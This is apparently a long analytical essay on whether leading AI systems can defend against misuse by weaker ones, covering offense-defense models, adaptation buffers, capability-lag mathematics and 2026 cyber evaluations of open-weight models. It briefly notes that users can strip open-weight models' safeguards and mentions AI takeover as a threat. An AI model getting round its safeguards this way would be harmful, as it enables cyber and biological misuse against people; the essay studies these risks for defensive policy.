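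Garfinkel and Dafoe's model may help explain an older dispute about whether defenders gain much by looking for flaws. The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued that they gain little, because attackers are unlikely to find the same ones. In the model, this holds when both sides invest little, but not when defenders can find most of the flaws.

The pattern also depends on nobody adding new flaws during the contest. In practice programmers do, so defenders must find flaws faster than new code introduces them. The pattern doesn't hold for every kind of conflict, either. The authors think it may apply to defense against drone swarms but probably not to missile defense.

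### One hundred flaws

An attacker often needs only one zero day. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and an attacker's system finds each one with a probability of 5%. If defenders have already fixed each flaw with probability *f*, the attacker's chance of finding at least one that still works is

P = 1 − (1 − 0.05 × (1 − f))^100

| Chance that defenders have fixed each flaw | Attacker's chance of success |
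|---|---|
| 0% | 99% |
| 50% | 92% |
| 90% | 39% |
| 99% | 5% |
| 99.9% | 0.5% |

Fixing half the flaws barely helps, because the attacker would still find 2.5 usable flaws on average. Even fixing 99% stops being enough if the small group's next system has a 50% chance of finding each flaw. The group's chance of success then returns to 39%, and defenders have to fix 99.9% of the flaws to bring it back to 5%.

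More attackers also raise the risk. With 99% of flaws fixed, there is about a 47% chance that at least one of 20 attackers searching independently succeeds. Adding more attackers can raise this to at most 63%, the chance that the defenders have missed at least one flaw.

All these figures assume that defenders are no more likely to have fixed the flaws the attacker finds than any others. That is doubtful if both sides use similar AI systems, because a weaker system would mostly find easy flaws, which a stronger one has probably found already. The attacker's chance then depends on the share of flaws within its reach that defenders have fixed. If they had fixed only half of all flaws but 99% of those the attacker would find, the attacker's chance would be 5% instead of 92%. If the stronger system finds everything the weaker one can, and defenders fix it all in time, the chance is zero.

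This overlap is the best argument for the relative view in cybersecurity, because defenders only need to stay ahead of attackers who search in the same way, rather than find nearly every flaw. Garfinkel and Dafoe also find that overlap favours the defender, and they suggest that automated tools may overlap more than human searchers. The evidence on human searchers, which they call inconclusive, points to little overlap. A small group that trained its system in an unusual way might still find flaws that the leading systems miss.

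The calculation also treats each patch as independent of the others, but many organisations install either all the available patches or none. If half install everything, an attacker who picks a victim at random succeeds about 50% of the time instead of 92%. But an attacker who can tell which organisations are behind will choose one of those and almost certainly succeed.

### What the relative view needs

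For a stronger system to protect people from a weaker one, five conditions have to hold:

- **The lead lasts.** Defenders have to stay ahead for as long as the weaker system remains a threat.
- **People under attack have access.** A company that keeps its best model to itself protects only itself. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, warn that people with little technical skill or poor internet connections may be unable to use AI to defend themselves.
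- **The defense arrives in time.** Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had not yet read Buterin's essay, asked people with similar hopes why nobody had built an AI system to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis before the problem appeared. One example doesn't settle the matter, but it shows that society can have the technology for a defense and still not build it beforehand.
- **Coverage is wide.** Corsi and colleagues observe that exploiting a weakness usually takes less coordination than defending everything, which needs many organisations to work together and keep adapting.
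- **Superior capability can block the harm.** Pilz and colleagues give a possible exception. Even a very capable protein predictor might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that a somewhat weaker model had designed.

Only the first condition is about the gap between the two systems. A small developer could trail the best systems by ten years and still harm a hospital that never received the better defense.

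Buterin adds three conditions for defense to work against an attacker with the world's strongest AI system. The attacker must not control the local forces that provide physical security, be able to hack every defense at once, or be able to persuade the public that defense is unnecessary. A small developer with an outdated system would struggle to do any of these. The relative view is therefore more plausible for small developers than for the dominant AI system that Buterin and Kokotajlo argue about.

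### Whether there is one balance to speak of

Some critics object that the debate wrongly assumes a single offense-defense balance. An essay on the blog The Course Correct illustrates this with three imaginary countries. Countryland has to spend three times as much as Nationplace to seize half of Nationplace's territory, which favors defense. To seize all of it, Countryland need only match Nationplace's spending, because the defenders would be stretched too thin. Against Stateground, Countryland would need to spend only half as much as the defender. The balance changes with the aim and the opponent, even though the technology stays the same.

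Defensive technology can also make attacks more attractive. In the same story, Countryland builds walls along its borders with both neighbours to keep Nationplace out. Stateground has biological weapons that it never dared to use because the disease might have spread back across the border. The walls remove that risk. The essay concludes that speeding up anything called "defensive" is naive, and that diplomacy and institutions matter more than most enthusiasts admit.

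Corsi and colleagues similarly argue that one AI system can favour attackers in one field and defenders in another. LeCun's slogan, "Good AI beats bad AI", therefore seems too vague to be true or false until somebody specifies the attack and the target.

This objection doesn't refute a more careful version of the relative view. In *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, Glaser and Kaufmann answered critics who said nobody could define or measure the balance. They defined it for one aim, capturing territory, by comparing the cost of the forces the attacker needs with the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. Garfinkel and Dafoe accept that each balance is specific to an aim, a form of conflict and a set of actors, and their models still give definite results for each case. A supporter of the relative view can likewise claim that stronger systems protect up-to-date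 web browsers, for example, without claiming that they protect everything.

Some of the complications also matter less for small developers. When either of two rival states might strike first, the essay considers both as attackers and multiplies the two balances. If Countryland's attack on Nationplace has a balance of 3:1 and Nationplace's attack on Countryland has one of 1:6, the product is 1:2, which favours attack overall. But the author agrees that it makes sense to treat society as always the defender against a lone terrorist with a biological weapon. The same seems true for most individuals and small groups who misuse an AI system.

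Attackers can still change targets. A group that finds banks well protected can try a water utility instead, so better defenses for banks might not reduce the total harm at all.

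## The view that a lead is worth the time it gives to prepare

A third view combines parts of the other two. It agrees with the absolute view that a capability is dangerous whenever a hostile group gets it, even if better systems exist by then. But it also values the lead, because today's best systems show what small developers will be able to do later, and governments, companies and hospitals can use the time in between to prepare. How much harm a small group can do once it catches up to that level depends on how well everyone else has prepared.

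### Frontier targets and fixed-capability targets

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner agrees with Hendrycks and colleagues about the threat from terrorists, but disagrees that the only remedy is to keep dangerous models out of the wrong hands indefinitely.

Her reason is that policies can aim at two kinds of targets. A frontier target concerns whichever systems are most advanced at the time. For example, a government might want to know how quickly companies are approaching human-level AI. Those systems always need the largest computing clusters, so the government knows where to look. A fixed-capability target concerns a particular ability, such as helping a novice to hack the US power grid or engineer smallpox in a garage. At first only the largest clusters can produce a model with that ability, but the cost of producing one falls until a government would have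 to watch almost everyone.

Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a small nuclear weapon kept shrinking. At first, inspectors could track large stocks and enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to investigate anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Nuclear technology has not developed like that, but she thinks AI is doing so.

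Whether a policy works therefore depends on its target. Export controls on chips cannot keep a cheap capability from a small group for long, but they might limit how many countries can build a cluster of several hundred thousand chips. Toner thinks misuse by terrorists is a fixed-capability problem, so controls that follow the frontier do not solve it.

### The adaptation buffer

Toner calls the lag between frontier models and widely available ones an "adaptation buffer". During this period, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can make society harder to hurt. For cyberattacks, she suggests helping critical infrastructure operators change their security practices, building the abilities of the best models into common security software, and planning how the economy would recover. For biological attacks, she suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, developing vaccines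 and antivirals that work against many pathogens, stockpiling protective equipment, and monitoring disease more closely. She is not an expert in either field and offers these only as examples.

Many of these measures do not need AI. If a model helped design a virus, a mask filters it out equally well whether or not a better model exists. This is the main difference from the relative view, which Toner addresses in a footnote. Some people have told her that only the frontier matters, because defenders can use each new model against attacks devised with an older one. She thinks this can work to some extent in some cases, but treats it as one of many uses of the buffer.

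One way to lengthen the buffer is to delay its end by keeping new frontier models private for a while before anyone publishes an equivalent. Toner supports limited restrictions of this kind. The other way is to start preparing sooner, by forecasting a capability before it fully arrives. AI companies already run trials that measure how much their models help people with the steps of making a biological weapon. When OpenAI reported that its models were close to helping novices create known biological threats, Toner concluded that the buffer for that capability had already begun.

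She acknowledges that a lead may not be enough. She writes that she doesn't "particularly like our chances" if several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and geopolitical turmoil. Even a single threat could leave too little time. Someone might discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, leaving no buffer. Infrastructure operators might also find the necessary changes too difficult.

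Toner also does not claim that her argument covers AI systems taking over. She is much less hopeful that societies could adapt to that, because they have long experience of adapting to powerful tools in the hands of bad people but none of dealing with machines more capable than humans.

Her disagreement with supporters of nonproliferation is often smaller than it looks. When she presses them, many turn out to want a delay of a year or two so that defenders can prepare, which is close to her position. Hendrycks and colleagues, however, want permanent restrictions, so her objection applies fully to them.

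### Where society can interrupt the harm

Toner's list of measures is informal. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, offer a more systematic way to find such measures. They divide the path from an AI capability to the damage it causes into five steps and ask what could interrupt each one. Their example is a criminal who uses AI to write fraudulent emails to the staff of an arms manufacturer.

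| Step | In the example | What could interrupt it |
|---|---|---|
| Development | A company trains a model that can write convincing emails | Training the model to refuse harmful requests |
| Diffusion | The criminal gets access to the model | Releasing the model in stages, or cutting off customers who break the rules |
| Use | The criminal writes to the staff | Avoidance: making staff contact details hard to find, or threatening punishment |
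| Initial harm | An employee is fooled and the criminal gets into secret files | Defense: training staff, flagging suspicious emails and letting few people open the files |
| Impact | The criminal sells the files to a foreign state, which copies a weapon | Remedy: planting false documents among the real ones |

Measures at the first two steps change which capabilities exist or who can get them. Bernardi and colleagues use the term "adaptation" only for measures at the last three, which reduce the damage from a capability that has already spread. They expect the early measures to become less practical as training gets cheaper, because rules that apply above an absolute level of capability would cover more and more small developers, and perhaps one day individual citizens. They argue that rules based on relative capability may stay practical for longer, but that society would still need to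 adapt. That seems right, because a rule that moves up with the frontier stops covering older capabilities, even if they are still dangerous.

The framework also includes much protection that doesn't depend on having a better model than the attacker. Against a cyberattack on the power grid, Bernardi and colleagues recommend using AI to find and fix flaws, which works better with a better model. But they also recommend backup power for hospitals and drills for restarting the grid, which would help just as much after an attack by human experts.

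Adaptation has worked before. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a companion post from AI Resilience, points out that road deaths rose with the number of cars for decades, then began to fall around 1970 although the number of cars kept growing. Seatbelts, airbags, speed limits and less tolerance of drink-driving all contributed. This precedent is only partly reassuring, because people made driving safer by learning from many separate accidents. A society cannot learn that way from a harm so large that it must prevent the first case.

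Bernardi and colleagues therefore want societies to prepare before the harm occurs. They describe a cycle of identifying risks, choosing responses, and then carrying out those responses and measuring the results. They call a society's capacity to do this its "resilience". Carrying out and measuring the responses is often the slowest part. For example, it took decades to reduce smoking after scientists understood the damage it did.

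### Resilience without extraordinary powers

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, recommend much the same policies for different reasons. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, they argue that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, and that its largest effects will take decades because organisations are slow to change. They also argue that protection against misuse has to come mainly from outside the model. A request for a persuasive email looks the same whether it comes from a marketer or a thief, but email filters and secure browsers can still stop the theft.

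They object that nonproliferation creates a single point of failure. If safety depends on keeping a model secret, one leak or one cheaper training method can remove all protection at once. Defenses spread across thousands of companies and laboratories usually fail one at a time. This is an advantage if society can tolerate some failures, but with a contagious pathogen, one failure might be enough to let it spread.

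Narayanan and Kapoor support several measures that would help however AI develops, such as early warning systems, more technical expertise in government and incentives for defenders to adopt AI. They also cautiously favour open-weight models, which give defenders wider access to good tools, though they admit that open weights could make a superintelligent system harder to control. Open release of frontier models conflicts with Toner's approach, because it removes the lag that gives people time to prepare.

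Kapoor and Narayanan returned to the subject in 2026, in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They were answering the journalist Derek Thompson, who had argued that AI's unpredictable new abilities justify extraordinary government action, including bans on selling some products. They call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it

- restricts an activity because of harm that people expect, before anyone has demonstrated it;
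- puts the burden on people who are not directly responsible, such as a company whose product somebody else misuses;
- bypasses the normal process of government, for example through an emergency declaration.

They don't reject every such measure, but the more of these features a measure has, the stronger the justification they want. They think nonproliferation can provide "a few months" at most, because rivals and open-weight models follow so closely. To get more time, a government would have to license model releases and restrict even paid access to capable models. They would rather use the few months to build resilience, and they accept milder measures, such as voluntary testing before release, that could give defenders more time.

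Kapoor and Narayanan's main evidence comes from the history of cybersecurity. For years, anyone has been able to download automated tools that find software flaws on a scale no person could match. Defenders came to rely on these tools, partly because they have better access to their own systems than attackers do. But Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the transition was painful. Early internet worms did billions of dollars of damage, and 15-year-olds brought down leading shopping sites. The history suggests that society can recover from a period of exposure, but it doesn't show that society can avoid one.

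Kapoor and Narayanan predict that AI will change the economy slowly because organisations take years to adopt new tools, but they acknowledge that an attacker can skip that process. If the prediction is right, defense will usually take a long time too, because hospitals, schools and power companies still have to go through it. They also admit that the American government is bad at the ordinary lawmaking and coordination that resilience needs, and that Washington has taken no concrete action even on measures both sides support. They added in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* (September 2026) that they had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in fields such as cybersecurity.

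### Short buffers and slow defenses

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a small group of organisations early access to Mythos, its most capable model for cybersecurity, so that they could find and fix flaws in their software. Project Glasswing, as the arrangement was called, was in practice an adaptation buffer. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, expected the buffer to be short, estimating in Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* that open-weight models would catch up at finding bugs in "something like six months". Later that year, Lawfare's *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* argued that open-weight models were already extremely useful to attackers. A model can be useful without matching Mythos, so some of the buffer may have remained, but not enough for slow institutions to rely on.

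Early access also achieves little by itself. Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), in *Beyond Glasswing*, compare it with a lockdown during a pandemic. China kept Covid-19 under control for about two years, but many elderly people remained unvaccinated and the vaccines were weaker than those used in the West. When the restrictions ended, a wave of deaths followed. Ee and Kraprayoon think restrictions on AI models could fail in the same way unless defenders complete three tasks in the time available:

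- **Triage.** Someone has to decide whom to help first, such as water and energy suppliers or the makers of software that many organisations share.
- **Translation.** Engineers have to turn a general model into tools for each setting, as Nouri also argues. A US health research agency is spending over $40 million on such tools for hospitals.
- **Distribution.** Engineers have to install the tools at organisations that cannot afford to hire their own.

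Ee and Kraprayoon also point out the drawbacks of a buffer, which delays the benefits of a new model, makes the developer's claims harder to check and divides organisations into those with access and those without.

Some defenses take far longer to build than any plausible lead would last. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), for instance, notes that work on the first submarine in the US Navy's newest nuclear-armed class began in 2020 and should finish in 2031.

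*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* warns that if AI speeds up science, an adversary may find ways to defeat such systems faster than anyone can modify them. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) raises a similar worry about AI that does AI research, since institutions already take years to understand and respond to a new technology. It adds that faster progress might push governments to act, and that better forecasting tools could help them adapt.

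### The timing condition

A simple comparison shows when the time is enough. Let T be the lag, measured from the day a capability first appears at the frontier to the day small developers have it. Let D be the time from that same first day until a target has its protection. If the steps follow one another, then

D = time to get access + time to build the protection + time to install it

exposed period = D − T if D is larger than T, and zero otherwise

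Each target has its own D. Some targets never get protection, so no lag is long enough to help them.

Suppose small developers get a capability six months after frontier developers do. Defenders need two months to get access to a frontier model, three to build a protective tool and five to install it everywhere, so D, the total time they need, is ten months. The last targets to receive the tool are exposed for four months. If the lag shrinks by a third, to four months, their exposure grows by half, to six months.

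The average target fares better, but its exposure grows faster as the lag shortens. If installation proceeds steadily from the fifth month to the tenth, a fifth of the targets have the tool before a six-month lag ends, and the average exposure across all targets is 1.6 months. With a four-month lag, no target has the tool in time, and the average rises to 3.5 months. Both averages assume that every target eventually gets the tool.

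Toner's two ways of lengthening the buffer have the same effect in this calculation. Starting every part of the work two months early would make up for losing two months of lag. But defenders can't start everything early. Although they can train staff and list their equipment before a new model exists, they can't build tools on that model until it does.

An exposed period creates an opportunity for harm, but an attack may never come. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) compares the interval between major AI advances with the time needed to respond. It cautions that existing safeguards may already cover a new capability, and that defenders aren't necessarily falling further behind when each response takes longer than that interval. Suppose a new dangerous capability appears every three months and each takes ten months to counter. Defenders with enough staff to work on four at once can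 keep up. With staff for only two, they finish one every five months on average, and the backlog grows. This is one way several threats at once could overwhelm the strategy, as Toner fears.

### A larger lead with the same lag

The timing condition does not depend on the size of the leader's advantage. Suppose small developers get a capability six months after the leader does, and defenders need ten months from its first appearance to prepare. If the leader's effective compute grows tenfold a year, the leader will have about 3.2 times as much by the time small developers get the capability as it had when the capability first appeared. If its effective compute grows a hundredfold a year, it will have ten times as much. The exposed period is four months in both cases.

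A stronger model can help only by shortening D. The following cases, in months, show how far that might go.

| Case | Lag | Access | Build | Install | D | Exposed period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 6 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 4 |
| Shorter lag | 4 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 6 |
| Stronger model speeds up building | 6 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 8 | 2 |
| Stronger model, but slower access | 6 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 4 |

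Even if the stronger model built the tool instantly, access and installation would still take seven months, leaving one month of exposure. To remove that month, the model would also have to speed up installation, which depends on testing, staff and the need to keep services running.

Access could realistically become slower, because developers have more reason to restrict a model the more dangerous it is. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) points out that a country can lose access because of price, a lack of infrastructure or another government's export decision, while its adversaries keep using frontier models to attack it. A larger lead at the frontier might not shorten that country's period of exposure at all.

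## How large the lead is and whether it lasts

The relative view holds only if defenders stay ahead, and the case for preparing holds only if the lag leaves enough time to prepare. How far small developers trail, and whether they ever catch up, depends largely on the measure used. The gap between the same two developers may close on one measure and keep growing on another.

### Meek and mighty metrics

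In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, three researchers at MIT, argued that the advantage of the biggest spenders will eventually shrink. According to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *AI* (2026), a research brief, they compared two developers who each begin by spending $1,000 on training. One raises its spending 3.6-fold every year, while the other, the "meek" one, never raises it. Better chips and algorithms help both. The researchers compared the two models' loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, which falls as effective compute C grows:

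L = A × C^(−α) + E

Here A and α are constants, and E is the part of the loss that compute cannot remove. Because both models' losses approach E, the gap between them widens at first and then shrinks towards zero.

Loss says little about what a model can do, however. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, a paper whose authors include the original three, asked which other measures behave in the same way. They write P(C) for performance at effective compute C, and assume that P never falls as C grows. Both developers start with C₀. The meek developer's effective compute then grows by a factor of a every year and the leader's by a larger factor, b. They call P a meek metric if, for every such a and b above 1 and every C₀,

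P(b^t × C₀) − P(a^t × C₀) → 0 as t → ∞

A metric is "mighty" if the gap on it doesn't vanish. That gap may keep growing or settle at a constant size.

The paper's first theorem is that every metric with an upper limit, such as a test scored from 0 to 100%, is meek. Both developers' effective compute grows without end, so both scores approach the same limit. The leader gets close to it first but then has almost no room to improve, so the gap shrinks.

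For a metric without a ceiling, the gap persists if the metric grows at least as fast as log log C and closes if it grows more slowly, assuming, as the theorem does, that growth is reasonably regular. The logarithm of b^t × C₀ is t ln b + ln C₀, so after one logarithm the leader's advantage still grows every year. But the ratio of the two logarithms settles at ln b / ln a, and a second logarithm turns that constant ratio into a constant difference. Log log C rises very slowly, since squaring C, from 10^20 to 10^40 for example, adds only 0.69. Almost any measure without a ceiling that people care about is therefore likely to be mighty. One example is the capability scale that Ho and colleagues fitted, which rises with the logarithm of compute, although each of the tests behind it has a maximum score.

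### From small errors to long tasks

A simple model of errors shows how two AI systems can converge and diverge at the same time. Fogelson and colleagues show that if answering a question takes a fixed number of steps, and the chance of a mistake at each step falls along with the loss, then the overall error falls roughly in proportion to C^(−α), where C is compute. Halving the error takes 2^(1/α) times as much compute, or about 90 times at a commonly used value of α.

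A 90-fold advantage in effective compute therefore halves the error, and an 8,100-fold advantage quarters it. The leader in the earlier worked example had about that advantage when algorithms improved 16-fold a year. Suppose the small developer's model fails at 4% of steps and the leader's at 1%. Their success rates per step, 96% and 99%, look close. But if a task has n steps and all of them must succeed, the longest task that a model with per-step error ε completes with probability q is

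n = ln q / ln(1 − ε)

The small developer's system therefore has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 17 steps, and the leader's has the same chance with about 69. The table below shows how these figures change if both developers' effective compute grows 8,100-fold, and then grows 8,100-fold again. Each cell lists the small developer's figure first.

| Stage | Success per step | Success on a 17-step task | Task length at 50% success |
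|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 96% and 99% | 50% and 84% | 17 and 69 steps |
| After 8,100-fold growth | 99% and 99.75% | 84% and 96% | 69 and 277 steps |
| After another 8,100-fold growth | 99.75% and 99.94% | 96% and 99% | 277 and 1,109 steps |

On the 17-step task, the gap in success rate falls from 34 percentage points to 3, while the gap in task length grows from 52 steps to 832. The formula assumes that steps succeed or fail independently and that one failure ruins the task. Real systems can sometimes correct a mistake, so the exact lengths are unreliable, but the two trends don't depend on them.

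Which trend matters depends on what the user wants from the system. Fogelson and colleagues imagine two software engineers. One has to check the code every few hours and wants it to be right each time, so she will eventually notice little difference between a cheap model and an expensive one. The other wants to hand over the longest task possible and will always prefer the expensive model.

An attacker whose plan takes 17 steps is like the first engineer. Once a cheap model carries out the plan 96% of the time, a better model's 99% makes little difference to the victims. In this respect a harm threshold behaves like a bounded metric, because a success rate can't exceed 100%. Fogelson and colleagues suggest that this may be true of harms such as automating a phishing campaign, reproducing a software flaw or guiding a novice through key steps in making a weapon. If they are right, even a developer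 on a fixed budget will eventually cross the threshold.

### A fixed target and an active opponent

The picture changes when the target fights back. Fogelson and colleagues illustrate this with chess, where playing strength can be put on a scale such that a player of strength x beats one of strength y with probability

x / (x + y)

A chess engine's strength, whose logarithm is its Elo rating, is a mighty metric because it may keep growing for many orders of magnitude as the engine gets more compute. Win rate against people cannot pass 100%, which makes it a meek metric. The computer that first beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, used hardware that was exceptional at the time, but a cheap smartphone could do it now.

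Suppose, for illustration, that a human champion has a strength of 1, a phone 1,000 and a data centre 100,000. The phone beats the champion 99.9% of the time and the data centre 99.999%, so the champion has no reason to care which one they are playing. Yet the phone would beat the data centre only 1% of the time.

The absolute view assumes that the target faces an attacker's AI without help from a stronger system, while the relative view assumes that a stronger system will defend it. Both can be right about their own case. If the target's defences stay the same, a developer that trails the leader eventually becomes as dangerous as the leader. If the defender uses the stronger system and responds to each attack, the trailing developer may stay outmatched permanently. But a defender who has the stronger system and never uses it is still vulnerable to the weaker one.

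Fogelson and colleagues don't treat every dangerous capability as meek. They say there may be no ceiling on how many targets an attacker can hit, how fast it can attack or how well it can adapt to active defenders. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy reports a similar exception to the original argument in adversarial settings, where a competitor with exponentially growing compute might keep extending its lead, at least until both sides approach perfect play.

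The chess comparison is too simple in one way, because both chess players need the same skill, while attack and defense may draw on different ones. A model that is slightly better at finding flaws may help attackers, while one that is better at writing patches helps defenders. A defender can therefore lead in general ability and still trail in the specific skill it needs.

### The gap can widen before it closes

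The convergence theorem describes the very long run and sets no date. In an appendix, Fogelson and colleagues give a stylised projection in which hardware improves 1.36-fold a year and algorithms 2.8-fold, while the leader's spending grows 3-fold a year. A developer with a fixed budget then moves along the leader's path at about 55% of the leader's speed. Both start level with GPT-4 in March 2023, and the leader's "time horizon" doubles every seven months. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

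These figures give the following results.

| Years after GPT-4 | Leader's time horizon | Fixed-budget developer's time horizon | Leader's success on a one-hour task | Fixed-budget developer's success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 hours | 22 minutes | 51% | 30% |
| 4 | 11 hours | 1.3 hours | 89% | 56% |
| 6 | 123 hours | 5 hours | 98% | 80% |
| 8 | 1,325 hours | 18 hours | 99.8% | 92% |

On the one-hour task, the gap is about 33 points after four years and less than 8 points after eight years. Anyone who looked only at the first four years would conclude that small developers were falling behind permanently.

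In the same figures, the lag grows as systems improve. The leader reaches a one-hour horizon after about two years, and the fixed-budget developer reaches it 1.6 years later. For a 16-hour horizon, the delay is 3.5 years. A small developer that trains its own systems eventually reaches every level, but it waits longer for each new one because a frontier system costs a larger multiple of its budget every year. These figures are not a forecast. Time horizons on software tasks have recently doubled about every 4.2 months, according to an estimate by the research group METR reported in Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026).

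The result also depends on several of the model's other assumptions. Some rewards are positional, meaning they depend only on rank. If a government gives a contract to whoever has the best model, the leader can keep winning the whole contract even as its lead in performance shrinks to almost nothing. The definition of a meek metric can't represent this, because it scores each developer separately. A race between an attacker and a defender to find the same flaw is also partly positional, since whoever finds it second may gain nothing.

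Leading companies keep their methods and data secret, which slows the followers, possibly by a lot. On metrics with a maximum score, though, the followers' results still converge with the leaders' as long as some improvements continue to spread.

Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithms such as the Transformer give larger gains at larger budgets, which also helps the leader. One way to model this is to let a new algorithm increase α, the exponent in the loss formula. A 10% increase has the same effect as raising effective compute to the power 1.1. This multiplies the effective compute of a developer with 10^22 operations by about 160, and that of one with 10^26 by about 400, so the ratio between them grows from 10,000 to about 25,000. Fogelson and colleagues treat this as faster growth in the leader's compute. The larger ratio doesn't change which metrics are meek, but the small developer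 has to wait longer.

The leader's spending might also stop growing exponentially if revenue fails to keep up. Fogelson and colleagues prove that the same metrics are meek when each developer's compute grows as a power of time instead, though convergence takes longer. If spending grew even more slowly, some gaps that would otherwise persist might close.

### The measured lag of open-weight models

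A small group that downloads its models avoids the delays that a fixed budget would cause, because the companies that publish those models can spend more each year. Researchers measure how far an open-weight model lags by finding when a closed model, one whose parameters stay private, first reached the same score.

Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests into one score. Sebastian Raschka (2026) used a similar index from the company Artificial Analysis in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has its own overall measure, and Digital Watch reports its result for one Chinese model in *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. Two other comparisons cover only cyberattack skills. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are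 Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and Epoch AI's Alexander Barry wrote *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, whose result Mantell and Stewart (2026) announced in October in *The Epoch Brief*.

| Source | Date | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability, average of leading open-weight models | 3 months (about 7 points) |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | The same, since January 2026 | 4 months (8 points) |
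| Digital Watch on CAISI | Tested April 2026 | General ability, DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber skills, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Cyber skills, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days (64 at release) |

The lag for any single model is quite uncertain. Epoch AI gives Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, a score of 151.6, with a confidence interval of 148 to 159. That interval includes the scores of both GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart. Averages over several models are more reliable.

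The lag also depends on the day of measurement, because it grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open-weight model. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1, a closed model that had come out 64 days earlier. A month later no open-weight model had beaten Kimi, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka counts only closed models that the public can use, and notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

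AISI's comparison has the most detailed design. Its researchers gave each model 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw or breaking a code, with five attempts at each. They also ran longer tests in simulated computer networks, including "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models from four months earlier on the short tasks and one from almost seven months earlier on the network attack. In 2025 AISI had measured lags of six to ten months.

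AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has only a few such tests. The simulated networks also have no defenders or security software, so the results don't show how a model would perform against an active opponent. The researchers made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so these may be slightly better than they appear. Removing the models' safeguards would not have been hard. CAISI points out that users who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards.

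How far DeepSeek V4 Pro trails the best systems depends on the test. It was about eight months behind on CAISI's overall measure but five months behind on AISI's short cyber tasks. In the simulated network it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier of cyber skills even when it came out.

These measurements don't show a clear trend. AISI found a narrowing gap in cyber skills, Epoch AI's average lag for general ability rose by a month, and Barry's later cyber estimate falls at the upper end of AISI's range. The methods differ too much to tell whether the lag grew between July and October. Nearly all of the estimates fall between two and eight months, and none suggests a lead of several years over a group that downloads its models.

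### One model, two very different gaps

The American lead in AI seemed to have almost disappeared in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), Kimi K3 beat the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI at front-end coding (building the parts of websites and apps that users see). Raschka puts its general lag at 95 days.

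A joint test by the British and American institutes, reported in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), gave a different impression. The models received 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and had to turn each one into a working attack. They got partial credit for each stage of an attack.

| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
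|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the 41 browser flaws | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws for which the model gained full control | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in "The Last Ones" (of 32) | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

The scores for GLM-5.2 and the leading models come partly from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, which also reports that neither Chinese model gained full control in any of the 41 cases. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes a similar pattern in separate tests, where Kimi K3 was clearly better than GLM-5.2 but had no verified success on the hardest set of problems.

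The institutes call their results preliminary, and they ran only a few tests. They also switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The comparison is therefore a fair measure of ability, but ordinary customers of the American companies don't get those abilities.

The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain the uneven gap. Michael Kratsios, a US government science adviser, has accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable model, though this remains unproven. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on Fable's outputs would learn much about programming but little about attacks. If this explanation is right, a company's safeguards can slow the spread of a dangerous skill even while other developers copy its model's general abilities.

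Errors that accumulate over a long task would produce a similar result. If an attack takes 60 steps, a model that fails at 1% of them completes it 55% of the time, while one that fails at 8% almost never does. Kimi K3's partial scores fit this explanation, since it often completed part of the attack. Both causes may contribute. General improvement would soon fix the accumulating errors, but a gap in the training material could last longer.

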